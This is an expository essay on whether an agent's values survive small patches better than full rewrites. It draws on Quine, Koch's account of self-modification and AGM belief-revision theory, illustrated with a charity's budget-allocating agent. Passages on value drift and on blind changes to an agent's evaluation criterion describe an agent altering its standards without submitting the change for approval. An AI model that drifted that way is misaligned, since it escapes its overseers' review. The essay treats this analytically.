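# Does Incremental Self-Revision Preserve an Agent's Values Better than Wholesale Rewriting?

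## What counts as a small revision, a wholesale rewrite and a preserved value?

Self-modification is change that an agent makes to its own workings. A person who breaks a habit does this modestly, and a program that can edit its own code may do it far more thoroughly. In incremental self-revision, the agent makes a series of edits, each of which keeps most of the previous version. In a wholesale rewrite, it replaces itself, or the part that holds its values, with a version it builds from scratch in one step. A value is a lasting standard by which an agent ranks outcomes or actions, whether the standard is written down or only shows in the agent's choices. Philosophy, the logic of belief change and experiments with neural networks all bear on which method better preserves values.

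Suppose a charity uses a software agent to divide a yearly budget among applicants, following a list of forty written rules. The first rule is "fund those in greatest need first", the second is "spread grants across all districts", and "reject late applications" is much further down. A flood then closes the post offices in a valley, and the lateness rule rejects applications from families whom the first rule favours. The agent can add an exception for disasters to the lateness rule and leave the other thirty-nine rules alone, or it can write a new two-page specification of the charity's purpose and build a new agent from that, carrying over none of the old rules. In either case, the resulting version is the agent's successor.

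The patch looks safer for the charity's values, and it may be, but the word "incremental" covers several different reasons for thinking so.

### Three senses of "incremental"

People call a change incremental because the step is small, because the successor inherits most of the old version, or because someone checks each change against an earlier version.

Step size is the distance between the versions before and after a change. One way to measure it is to run both versions on the same hundred test applications and count the decisions that differ. Inheritance is how many of the old rules, or how much of the old code, pass into the successor. A check can compare the new version with the one just before the change or with the original. An original used as the fixed reference for every later change is called an anchor. The table gives invented figures for the charity's agent.

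| Change | Decisions altered, out of 100 | Old rules inherited | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the flood exception | 2 | 39 intact, 1 amended | Previous version |
| Swap the top two rules | 45 | All 40, in a new order | Previous version |
| Add a thirtieth patch after twenty-nine others | 2 | Nearly all | Original version |
| Rebuild from the specification, then adjust until the results match the old ones | 2 | None | Original version |
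| Rebuild and switch over at once | 45 | None | None |

Swapping two rules barely changes the text but redirects a large part of the budget, while a careful rebuild that discards every rule may change almost no decisions.

The choice of baseline matters most over a long series of patches. Suppose the agent accepts a patch only if it changes at most 2 of the 100 decisions. If it compares each patched version with the one before, thirty patches can all pass while the last successor differs from the original on as many as 60 decisions, because the changes can add up. The total may well be smaller, since some patches will affect the same cases or undo one another. This accumulated difference between an agent's present values and its original ones is called drift. If the agent instead compares every patched version with the original, the total never exceeds 2 decisions, however long the series.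 But once the flood exception has used up that allowance, the agent must refuse the next correction, even a good one.

Of these properties, only inheritance separates incremental self-revision from wholesale rewriting by definition. A rebuilt agent can also behave much like its predecessor, and its builder can check it against an anchor. So if an agent keeps its values after small, checked edits, the reason may be the small size of the changes or the checking, and a rebuild could have had both.

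### Four things that can survive a change

"Preserved" is also unclear. A trustee of the charity who asks whether the agent still has its old values might mean its stated principles, its priorities or its behaviour. The principles are preserved if the successor keeps them sentence for sentence. The priorities are preserved if the successor follows the same principle as before when two of them conflict. Swapping the top two rules changes the priorities but keeps every sentence. Behaviour is preserved if the successor makes the same decisions on the same applications. It is the hardest of the three to verify in full, because the applications that matter include kinds that nobody has sent in yet.

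The trustee might also care whether the former self would approve of the successor, meaning that the old version, given an accurate account of the successor, would choose to hand over to it. The argument that agents with goals will protect those goals from change depends on this kind of approval. Approval and unchanged behaviour can easily occur without each other. The old agent approves of the flood exception because it changes how the agent acts. It might refuse to approve a successor that had matched every past decision by copying the records, without applying any standard of need.

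An agent's behaviour can change while its stated principles stay the same. Suppose the charity's agent has always judged need by household income. Many applicants leave that line blank, so the agent patches its scoring procedure to estimate their need from their letters. Later, for consistency, it scores everyone by the letter. Families who describe their troubles fluently and at length move up the list, ahead of families who write two lines. The money now goes to different people, although the agent never edited the rule "Fund those in greatest need first". It still ranks that rule above all others and would cite it if asked.

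The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar case in logic. *Resolving Quine's Conflict*, by Bryant, recounts that in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) Quine considers a logician who applies to "and" the laws that ordinarily govern "or", and the reverse. On Quine's view, this logician has learned nothing new about conjunction and has only begun to write one word for the other. Of a logician who rejects the law of non-contradiction, Quine writes that "when he tries to deny the doctrine he only changes the subject". Quine thinks the meaning of a connective consists only of the signs and the laws by which people use them. "Need" is probably different, because people can argue that a scoring procedure gets need wrong, which assumes that the word means something apart from the procedure. Still, anyone who compares the old and new rule books sentence by sentence will miss a change in how a word is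 used. Quine also allows that a person may have good reasons for changing the subject, so such a change is not automatically a mistake.

People show the same gap between what they profess and what motivates them. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, cites experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants explained and defended choices they had not made. An agent's sincere account of its principles is therefore weak evidence about the standards that govern its decisions.

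### Quine's web and the maxim of minimum mutilation

Quine's work is also the usual starting point for the idea that, when something has to change, less change is better. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) attacked two assumptions: that a sharp line divides truths of meaning from truths of fact, and that experience can confirm or refute each statement on its own. He proposed that experience tests beliefs together, and he described all of knowledge, from casual geography to the laws of logic, as a man-made fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When a prediction fails, some belief has to change, but the failure does not determine which one. A person can hold on to any statement by adjusting enough of the others, if necessary by claiming to have hallucinated. Conversely, Quine held that "no statement is immune to revision", including the laws of logic.

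Quine illustrates how people choose which statements to revise with the example "there are brick houses on Elm Street". If some experience counted against it, people could in principle accommodate that experience by revising physics, but nobody would. "Our natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible" leads people to give up the statement about the houses, along with a few others on the same topic. Quine pictures such statements as near the edge of the fabric and the statements of theoretical physics, logic and ontology as nearer the centre.

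The picture bears on how to measure a revision, because a change at the centre spreads. Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, attributes this to dependence rather than to the generality of central statements. People use a general law of logic to infer other things and to connect theory with observation, so if they reject it, they must find new support for those other beliefs or drop them. Generality doesn't explain the spread, because someone who rejects the law can keep many of its instances, just as a person who stops believing that all swans are white can go on believing that most of the swans on the lake are white. Carlson accordingly pictures the web as a wheel, with branching spokes that grow from the hub out to the rim. Beliefs can also be hard to dislodge without being central. For example, people guard plain observations closely because these give the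 whole system its contact with experience.

If an agent's values have this kind of structure, the number of edited sentences is a poor measure of how large a revision is. Removing the lateness rule changes how the charity's agent treats late applicants, and little else. But without "fund those in greatest need first", the agent has no reason to keep a dozen lower rules about income, dependants and rent, even though they don't contradict anything.

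Quine speaks of a "maxim of minimum mutilation" in *Philosophy of Logic*. Carlson explains that rejecting a whole theory and starting again because one prediction failed would be an over-reaction, and that one should revise only as much as it takes to restore equilibrium. This reasoning gives the charity's agent a strong argument for the patch.

Quine treated conservatism as one consideration among several. In the 1951 paper it "figures" in the choice of what to revise, as does the search for simplicity, and the edge of the system must still fit experience. Rott's *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* condenses this into three criteria: the new system fits experience, is simple, and disturbs the old one as little as possible. The third later became the professed guiding idea of AGM theory, the standard formal theory of belief revision. Lecture notes on a later book by Quine and Ullian, *PHL220.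 Quine and Ullian, C5 and C6*, give a longer list of virtues for a hypothesis, including conservatism, modesty (entailing less than its rivals do), simplicity, generality and refutability.

These considerations can conflict. Bryant cites Quine's remark that mathematicians accept the irrational numbers, despite the added complexity, because they round out arithmetic and simplify computation. Quine's own examples of revision are large: Kepler superseded Ptolemy, Einstein superseded Newton, and Darwin superseded Aristotle. Yet he defends classical logic partly on the ground that its rivals are less simple and less familiar. As Bryant complains, he does not explain how to weigh one such loss against another. This omission matters to the charity's agent because its rule book, after thirty patches, contains exceptions to exceptions. A rebuild would now be simpler, but a thirty-first patch would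 be more conservative.

Quine doesn't give a fixed version to measure change against either. In his account, each person starts from an inherited body of belief and adjusts it as new experience arrives, so the disturbance to minimise is disturbance to the current system. A long series of such adjustments could take the system far from its first version without any one of them breaking the maxim.

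### How deep a change goes

Two edits of equal length can also differ in what they reach. Koch separates three parts of any system that can change. Rules constrain what the system does. Mechanisms transform the rules. Criteria serve to judge whether a transformation is worth keeping. In the simplest case Koch writes the relation, in slightly simplified notation, as

R₀(t+1) = M(R₀(t), N, W)

Here R₀ is a low-level rule, M is the mechanism that updates it, N is the criterion, and W is the state of the surroundings. The rule at the next moment depends on M, N and W, and M and N stay fixed while the rule changes.

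Koch derives four regimes from this, ordered by the deepest part that a change reaches. In the fixed regime, the system acts and nothing in its organisation changes. In the local regime, it changes a low-level rule, as the charity's agent does when it adds the flood exception. In the structural regime, it changes the rules that control other rules or the mechanisms of revision. The agent would do this if it reordered its priorities, or if it decided to rewrite a rule after every complaint instead of reviewing complaints once a year. In the evaluative regime, the system changes the criterion for keeping a revision. Suppose the agent used to keep a revision if more money then reached poor families, and now keeps it if fewer people complain. That edit might take one line, but every later revision would have to pass the new test.

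Depth is also independent of whether the system represents what it is changing. Koch calls a change reflexive if such a representation helps cause the change, and blind if no such representation is involved. A deep change can be blind, as when the charity's agent gradually starts judging revisions by complaints without representing this as a change of standard. The agent would then never submit the change for approval.

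A bad edit to a low-level rule damages a skill, but a bad edit to something deeper, the mechanism of revision, can damage the ability to notice and repair later errors. Changing the criterion raises a further difficulty, which Koch calls the evaluative lock, because something has to approve the new criterion. If the old criterion does, the new one has only the old one's authority in that respect. If another criterion does, one has to say what it is and how it relates to the old one. Koch describes ways criteria can change nonetheless. Surroundings can reshape them without any decision. A person can commit to an experience knowing that it will alter their preferences in ways they cannot foresee. An artificial system that can copy itself could try the new criterion on an isolated copy and judge the results by its existing standards. Even then, some standard has to stay fixed during the judging.

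The former self's approval is therefore easiest to understand when a change is shallow, because the same criterion applies before and after it. Koch adds that when rules, mechanisms and criteria can all change, one can no longer point to a stable part that makes the successor the same system. A wholesale rewrite opens all three to change at once, although a builder may copy the old criterion into the new version. A long enough series of small edits could also replace all three.

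Behaviour alone does not show how deep a change went. If the charity's agent starts to fund different families, it may have a new rule, a new way of making rules or a new standard for judging them. Koch proposes to tell some of these apart with a transfer test, in which the system is given several new tasks and observed as it learns. A local change should leave how it learns mostly unchanged, while a structural change should show up across all the tasks.

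For Koch, whether a change counts as self-modification also depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. If the charity's staff write the new specification and build the new agent, the agent has not modified itself. If the boundary includes both agent and staff, the larger system has modified itself, but the original agent has gained no new powers. As of March 2026, Koch knew of no uncontroversial example of an artificial system that had revised its own criterion of evaluation. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites the code it uses to improve itself, still used selection criteria that people had set.

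### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Most of the experimental evidence about lasting change in artificial systems comes from neural networks, which have no written rules to read. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training. During training, an algorithm called an optimizer repeatedly runs the network on examples, uses a loss function to measure how bad the outputs are, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Koch gives the standard equation, θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on new data, starting from its old weights. Training from scratch discards those weights and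 is the closest equivalent to the charity's rebuild. A language model, a network that produces text, normally keeps its weights fixed while people use it, though new instructions in its input can change what it does. In Koch's vocabulary, the weights are rules, the optimizer is a mechanism and the loss function is a criterion. The optimizer and the loss function usually belong to the developer, so fine-tuning is done to a model and counts as self-modification only if the system's boundary includes the training machinery.

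## Does the theory of belief revision really require the smallest change?

Quine stated the maxim of minimum mutilation without giving a way to measure the damage. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson took up the maxim in a formal theory published in 1985 and known by their initials as AGM. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, says the theory is motivated by a "criterion of informational economy": information usually takes effort to get, so an agent should not lose any of it unnecessarily. The theory's postulates do not enforce this criterion, which would have given patching a formal advantage over rewriting. They allow an agent to discard everything it believed as soon as one belief turns out to be false.

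Like Quine, Gärdenfors holds that logic alone does not determine which beliefs to give up. The postulates therefore set conditions that any way of choosing them must meet.

### The eight postulates

AGM represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. If Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X, then K = Cn(K). Nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s supplied much of the framework, read K as what the agent is committed to believing.

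An agent can change K in three ways. In expansion, written K+p, it adds p and whatever follows logically, and removes nothing even if the result is contradictory. In contraction, K÷p, it gives up p and adds nothing. In revision, K∗p, it accepts p and gives up whatever it must to stay consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* sets out the standard postulates for revision. In the table, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∈ means "is in", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

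| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent accepts the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The agent believes nothing beyond what its old beliefs and the new sentence imply together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If the new sentence does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all. |
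| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is | The agent contradicts itself only if the new sentence does. |
| Extensionality | If p and r are logically equivalent, then K∗p = K∗r | The wording of the news makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K∗(p ∧ r) ⊆ (K∗p)+r | Learning p and r together yields nothing beyond learning p and then adding r. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬r ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+r ⊆ K∗(p ∧ r) | If r is compatible with the result of learning p, learning both yields all that adding r afterwards would. |

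The first six postulates are basic, and the other two, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, are supplementary. Rott showed that, given the basic six, both supplementary postulates hold exactly when K∗(p or r) equals K∗p, K∗r, or the overlap of the two. An agent that learns "the road or the bridge is out" must respond as it would to news that the road is out, or to news that the bridge is out, or keep only the beliefs those two responses share. This condition makes the agent's responses to different pieces of news cohere, but it doesn't require any of them to preserve a set amount of old belief.

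### Building a revision from a contraction

The Levi identity reduces revision to the two simpler operations:

K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

To accept p, the agent first stops believing not-p (contraction), then adds p and draws the consequences (expansion). Only contraction involves a choice.

Let p be "the valley post office is shut" and q be "the Costa family has three children". Suppose the charity's agent believes ¬p and q, so that K = Cn(¬p, q). After the flood, the agent learns p. It must first contract K by ¬p, and to do that it looks for remainders. A remainder is a subset of K that does not imply the unwanted sentence but would imply it if any removed sentence were restored. The set of all remainders of K for a sentence x is written K⊥x.

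Here there are two. One contains q and its consequences. The other contains the consequences of "exactly one of p and q is true", a sentence that the agent believed only because it believed ¬p and q. In partial meet contraction, the main construction of the 1985 paper, a selection function γ picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the agent retains what they have in common:

K÷x = ⋂γ(K⊥x)

| Remainders selected | What the agent believes after the contraction | What it believes after adding p |
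|---|---|---|
| The one with q | q | The post office is shut, and the Costas have three children. |
| The one with "exactly one of p and q" | Exactly one of p and q is true | The post office is shut, and the Costas do not have three children. |
| Both | p or q | The post office is shut. |

Selecting a single remainder every time is called maxichoice contraction. It loses as little as logic permits, so it is the most literal version of the smallest-change principle, but it works badly. Doyle (1991) reports in *Rational Belief Revision* that a revision that goes through maxichoice contraction and contradicts an old belief always leaves the agent with an opinion on every question its language can express. If the charity's agent had no idea whether the mayor owned a dog, then on learning that the post office was shut, it would come to believe either that the mayor did or that the mayor did not.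 To give up its belief that the post office is open while losing as little as possible, the agent has to allow for just one fully detailed situation in which the post office is shut. Once it accepts that the post office is shut, that situation is the only one left.

Selecting every remainder, called full meet contraction, goes to the other extreme and leaves only the new sentence and its consequences. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson wanted something in between, and they proved that the partial meet revisions are exactly the operations that satisfy the six basic postulates. So they rejected the rule of least possible loss and replaced it with an approach that depends on how the agent selects remainders.

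### Entrenchment and Rott's example

Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed to guide the selection by entrenchment, an ordering of sentences by how reluctantly the agent would give them up. The idea was that the agent should usually give up a report of a single fact before a law of nature, which explains a great deal. Gärdenfors presents entrenchment as a way to avoid defining the quantity of information that a change loses, which had proved hard to do. The ordering has to meet five conditions, where x ≤ y means "y is at least as entrenched as x".

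| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z | The ordering has no cycles of strict preference. |
| Dominance | If x implies y, then x ≤ y | A consequence is at least as entrenched as what implies it, because giving up the consequence means giving up its source too. |
| Conjunctiveness | x ≤ (x ∧ y) or y ≤ (x ∧ y) | Giving up "x and y" means giving up at least one of them. |
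| Minimality | If K is consistent, then x ∉ K exactly when x ≤ y for every y | Sentences that the agent does not believe are at the bottom. |
| Maximality | If y ≤ x for every y, then x is a logical truth | Only logical truths are at the top. |

The rule for contraction is that x stays in K÷y exactly when x is in K and either y < (y or x) or y is a logical truth. For revision, Rott uses a version that is easier to apply:

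K∗p = Cn({x ∈ K : ¬p < x} ∪ {p})

The agent keeps every belief that is strictly more entrenched than ¬p, adds p, and draws the consequences.

Rott's example shows that this rule does not do what people usually say it does. Suppose the charity's agent ranks the four possible situations, or worlds, by plausibility:

1. The post office is open, and the Costas have three children.
2. The post office is open, and they do not.
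3. The post office is shut, and they have three children.
4. The post office is shut, and they do not.

World 1 is what the agent believes. The lower the first world in which a sentence is false, the more entrenched the sentence is.

| Belief | First world in which it is false | After learning that the post office is shut |
|---|---|---|
| q: the Costas have three children | 2 | Kept |
| ¬p: the post office is open | 3 | Dropped |
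| If q, then ¬p | 3 | Dropped |
| If p, then q | 4 | Kept |

Apart from logical truths, only "if p, then q" is more entrenched than ¬p. Together with p it implies q, so the revised set is Cn(p, q), the set of sentences true in world 3. The belief q, that the Costas have three children, was no more entrenched than ¬p, but it returns as a consequence. Neither q nor "if q, then ¬p" implies ¬p alone, but together they do, so the agent had to give up at least one. It gave up "if q, then ¬p" and kept q, the less entrenched of the two.

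The outcome is reasonable. The agent believed "if the Costas have three children, then the post office is open" only because it thought the post office was open. The number of children has no bearing on whether the post office is open, so once the agent learns that it is shut, it has no reason to believe the conditional.

Rott's Observation 2 generalizes the example. News is moderately surprising if it contradicts a belief that is more entrenched than some other belief. Whenever an agent accepts consistent, moderately surprising news a and retains anything beyond what a implies, there are two old beliefs that imply ¬a together but not separately, and the agent keeps the less entrenched one and drops the other. One can build such a pair from an old belief b that is less entrenched than ¬a and a sentence c that the agent believes after the revision but that does not follow from a. The agent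 keeps "(¬a and b) or (a and c)" and drops "¬a or ¬c". In the charity's example, a is p, and b and c are both q, so the formulas reduce to "q" and "if q, then ¬p".

The slogan "give up the least entrenched beliefs" does hold in one kind of case, when the conjunction of the two beliefs is logically equivalent to ¬a, because the ordering records what the agent would do if it had to give up one of exactly those two. Rott thinks Observation 2 exposes a fault in the slogan that people have used to explain the AGM procedure, not in the procedure itself.

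### Sets of changed beliefs do not identify a smallest change

The more basic form of the principle, that an agent should change its beliefs as little as possible, has a problem even earlier. When a new sentence contradicts an old belief, the candidates for the revised belief set are all the consistent, logically closed sets that contain the new sentence. For the charity's agent, these are Cn(p), Cn(p, q) and Cn(p, ¬q). Moving from K to a candidate means losing some sentences and gaining others. One change would clearly be smaller than another if the set of sentences lost or gained in the first were a proper subset of the set lost or gained in the second. Rott's Observation 1 is that no two candidates are related in this way.

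To prove this, let K contain ¬a, and let K′ and K″ be two different candidate revisions of K that accept a. One contains a sentence that the other lacks, so suppose x is in K″ but not in K′.

- The sentence "not a, or x" is in K, because ¬a is, and in K″, because x is. It is not in K′, since K′ contains a and would then have to contain x. So K′ changes the agent's mind about this sentence and K″ does not.
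- The sentence "a and x" is in K″. It is not in K′, which lacks x, and it is not in K, which is consistent and contains ¬a. So K″ changes the agent's mind about this sentence and K′ does not.

Each candidate therefore makes a change that the other avoids. The charity's agent loses the belief "the post office is open, or the Costas have three children" if it forgets about the Costas, and gains the belief "the post office is shut, and the Costas have three children" if it remembers them.

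By this standard every candidate is a minimal change. Rott then sees two ways to read the principle. Either the agent may choose any candidate, or it should keep only what all the candidates have in common, which is the new sentence and its consequences. Rott calls a revision with that outcome amnesic.

Counting the changed beliefs does not help. *Reason maintenance and belief revision* mentions the number of beliefs added and removed as one of the simplest measures of a change, alongside comparison of the sets themselves. If logically equivalent sentences count as one, the charity's agent has 16 sentences to consider, and each of the three candidates differs from K on exactly 8. Adding a third question on which the agent has no opinion, such as whether the mayor owns a dog, raises the total to 256 sentences and makes the count favour forgetting. Keeping the belief about the Costas changes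 the agent's mind on 96 sentences, while forgetting it does so on only 72. This happens because any belief that the agent keeps combines with p to produce new beliefs, which also count as changes.

It also doesn't help to count only true beliefs because false ones are not worth preserving. Rott proves that an agent that loses as few truths as possible must end up with an opinion on every question, much as under maxichoice. An agent that corrects a mistake also always loses some truth, unless it becomes omniscient. Suppose the charity's agent wrongly believes that the post office is open, and so also believes "the post office is open, or the river peaked at midnight". The second belief is true because the river did peak at midnight, though the agent doesn't know that it did. When the agent learns that the post office is shut, it gives up both beliefs.

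### Amnesic revision satisfies every postulate

This matters largely because the postulates themselves allow extreme losses. For example, they allow an agent to add news that is compatible with its beliefs but, when the news contradicts them, to discard them all and believe only the news and its consequences.

This policy satisfies all six basic postulates. Closure, Success, Consistency and Extensionality clearly hold, and Vacuity applies only when p does not contradict K. Inclusion also holds, because it limits the agent's beliefs to those in the expansion K+p. When p contradicts K, K+p is contradictory and therefore contains every sentence, so the limit excludes nothing. A recent survey, *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), still mistakenly explains Inclusion as preserving as much of the original belief set as possible, although the formula beside that explanation does not require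 this.

Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, calls the amnesic policy, under which an agent responds to every contradiction by starting again, the "trivial update" and considers it clearly unsatisfactory. According to *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013), the six basic postulates are "much too permissive" by themselves, and the supplementary ones are meant to restrict what they allow. But the amnesic policy satisfies the supplementary postulates too, as Dalal (1988) had already pointed out in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*. Tennant (2006), in *On the degeneracy of the full AGM-theory of theory-revision*, went further and gave a general method for producing "bizarre revisions" that satisfy all eight postulates.

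An amnesic revision is a wholesale rewrite of the agent's beliefs. For example, when the charity's agent learns that one post office is shut, it loses its records of every family, district and road. AGM's postulates permit this as well as a careful patch, so they do not by themselves prove that rational agents patch their beliefs.

### Recovery and the representation theorems

Defenders of the smallest-change reading can reply that the place to look is contraction. A contraction only removes beliefs, so one contraction is plainly smaller than another if it removes only some of the same sentences. AGM also has a postulate for contraction, called Recovery, that limits the loss:

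K ⊆ (K÷x)+x

Under the Recovery postulate, an agent that gives up x and then adds x again must get back everything it had. This fits someone who loses and then regains the belief that there is a dollar in their pocket, but it fits other cases badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The reader discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. A reliable source then confirms that she had a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, even though only the novel supports that belief.

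Even where Recovery is plausible, it doesn't help preserve old beliefs in revision. To satisfy it when giving up ¬p, the agent must retain "p or y" for each old belief y, so that y returns if ¬p does. But in a revision the agent then adds p, which already implies "p or y", so the sentences Recovery protects are redundant. Full meet contraction satisfies Recovery and still leads to amnesia, as the last row of the charity's contraction table shows. Rott likewise observes that Recovery's effects "evaporate completely" once contraction becomes a step in revision.

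Dropping Recovery is not easy either. Rott and Pagnucco studied an alternative, severe withdrawal, in which the agent keeps only beliefs strictly more entrenched than the one it gives up. Under that rule, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, either giving up the belief about her car would make her lose the one about Shakespeare, or the reverse. According to the encyclopedia, the search for a plausible contraction of belief sets without Recovery is still open.

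The representation theorems support a more substantial reply. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that a revision satisfies all eight postulates exactly when the agent arranges worlds in nested spheres around its present beliefs and, on learning p, moves to the nearest worlds where p is true, which sounds like minimal change. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) likewise describes several of the postulates, in Katsuno and Mendelzon's equivalent version, as implementing minimal change "of some sort".

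The amnesic agent also passes this test. It has an arrangement of spheres in which all the worlds outside its present beliefs are equally near, so the nearest worlds where p is true are all the worlds where p is true. Grove's theorem guarantees that some ordering exists, but the ordering need not track similarity, importance or anything else that would make "nearest" mean "least changed". Rott notes that one could even reverse an ordering, pick the farthest worlds, and satisfy the same mathematics. The theorem does establish that a single ordering accounts for all the agent's responses. This is a substantial form of consistency, but an agent can have it and still lose nearly all its earlier beliefs.

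### Belief bases

Several of these difficulties come from logical closure. A belief set that contains "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*" also contains "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", and AGM treats both as equally genuine beliefs. The sentences that made every candidate look minimal in Rott's proof were merely derived in this way, and so was the conditional about the Costas and the post office.

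Sven Ove Hansson and others therefore developed a theory of belief bases. A base is a set of sentences, usually finite, that the agent holds independently of one another. The agent revises the base and gives up any belief that no longer follows from it. If the charity's base is {¬p, q} and the agent learns p, the only remainder is {q}, so the new base is {p, q}. The agent doesn't need a ranking of worlds to reach this result.

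Contraction of a base obeys a postulate called Relevance, which does limit losses. The agent may drop a sentence from the base only if that sentence, together with others in the base, helped imply what the agent is giving up. The sentence about the Costas did not help imply that the post office was open, so it has to stay. This rules out amnesia in the example, even if the agent cautiously keeps only what all the remainders share. Maxichoice also becomes harmless. Picking one maximal subset of a base does not force the agent to have an opinion on everything, which follows from a result of Bernhard Nebel's that Doyle reports.

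The protection depends on how the agent has divided up its beliefs. Suppose it had stored the same information as one entry, "the post office is open and the Costas have three children". On learning that the post office is shut, it would have to delete the whole entry, including its belief about the Costas. An agent that keeps all its beliefs in one long conjunction is amnesic, even though it satisfies the same postulate that protects the agent with separate entries.

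Different bases can also lead agents with the same beliefs to opposite conclusions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob holds the first, and also that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Each has made a small change to his base. Belief-set theorists can reproduce the difference by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions, so both approaches need information about how the beliefs are connected, in addition to the beliefs themselves.

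### Distance and relevance

We can also define "smallest" by a distance between worlds that applies to every revision. Dalal measures this distance by counting the atoms, the basic sentences from which the language builds all others, on which two worlds differ. The agent starts from the worlds compatible with its beliefs and allows the truth value of one atom to change. If p is still false in every world it can reach, it allows another change, and it repeats this until p is true in at least one of them. From "open, three children", one change leads to "shut, three children", while "shut, not three children" takes two. The agent therefore concludes that the post office is shut and still believes that the Costas have three children.

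Dalal proves that this method satisfies the AGM postulates and shows that it keeps more of the agent's old beliefs than amnesic revision does. Its result also does not depend on how the agent stores those beliefs. Suppose an agent believes that the road and the bridge are both open, and learns that at least one is closed. Under Dalal's method, it concludes that exactly one is closed. Four other methods from the 1980s, applied to the old belief as a single conjunction, leave the agent believing only that at least one is closed. Two of those four would give Dalal's answer if the agent stored its beliefs about the road and the bridge separately.

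The result of counting atoms still depends on which atoms are chosen, as an example of Parikh's shows. A parent believes that two children, Vikram and Uma, are out at a film, and then finds Uma at home. If the atoms are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", the smallest change is that Uma came home alone. If the atoms are "the children are in the same situation, both home or both out" and "Uma is home", the smallest change is that both came home. The two vocabularies can express the same facts. Most parents would prefer the one with "same situation", because they know that the children usually travel together, but Dalal's count doesn't reflect that knowledge unless someone builds it into the atoms. The count also treats all atoms as equally important. Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999) generalise the approach to any distance between worlds, so the agent can give some differences more weight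 but must decide how much.

Parikh proposes protecting beliefs by subject matter. If someone believes only that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful, then meets Susan and changes their mind about her, the belief about Barbara should stay as it is. Parikh's axiom (P) requires this. If a belief set divides into parts that share no vocabulary, new information about one part must not change the others. AGM alone is weaker, because it permits an ordering in which the nearest world with a shut post office is one where the Costas do not have three children. An agent with that ordering who learns that the post office is shut also changes its mind about the family. *Respecting Relevance in Belief Change*, in The Informational Turn, gives a contraction of the same kind. Kourousias and Makinson (2007), in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*, confirm that partial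 meet revision can fail Parikh's test and explain how to modify it so that it passes.

Axiom (P) rules out amnesia across the whole belief set, and Parikh proves that it is compatible with the six basic postulates. But it may not require the agent to keep any beliefs within the affected part. In the revision that Parikh constructs for the proof, the agent forgets everything it believed about every subject the news touches and keeps the rest. How much the agent keeps therefore depends on how separable its beliefs are. If someone had believed that Barbara made her money as Susan's agent, the two subjects would be connected, and news about Susan could make them lose the belief about Barbara. Williams and co-authors have also proved that (P) is inconsistent with the best-known postulates for series of revisions.

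### What the theory does guarantee

Vacuity is the strongest protection AGM gives to old beliefs. It requires the agent to keep all of them when the news is compatible with them. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* calls such revisions mild and those that contradict an old belief severe. An agent whose beliefs are incomplete but correct faces only mild revisions from true news, so an amnesic policy would not harm it.

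Severe revision guarantees that every belief strictly more entrenched than the one the news contradicts will survive, because the agent keeps all such beliefs before it adds the news. Beliefs at or below that level survive only if the more entrenched beliefs, combined with the news, imply them, as happened with the belief about the Costas. To this extent, it is correct that agents give up their least entrenched beliefs. An agent can therefore protect a belief against a whole class of surprises by ranking it above every belief that those surprises could contradict.

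In the amnesic agent's ordering, all beliefs except logical truths are at the same level. None is above the belief that the news contradicts, so the guarantee protects none of them. The AGM postulates allow this ordering, and Almeida and Casals remark that AGM gives little guidance on how to obtain a better one from users, data or experts. Applying a good ordering exactly can also take too much computation for a large system. So an agent that revises by the AGM postulates preserves what matters to it if its ordering already places those things high enough.

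## Can rules for revising beliefs be applied to values?

AGM theory came partly from the study of law. Before they worked with Gärdenfors, Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, studied what happens when a lawmaker removes something that several rules jointly imply, which can be done in more than one way. Legal rules, like values, guide what people do, so the theory might suit values too. Logicians have since adapted it to rankings of options, codes of rules and desires that depend on beliefs. Much of the theory survives in these adaptations, but someone still has to supply an ordering of what to give up first, which is also the main gap in the original theory.

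### Revising a ranking

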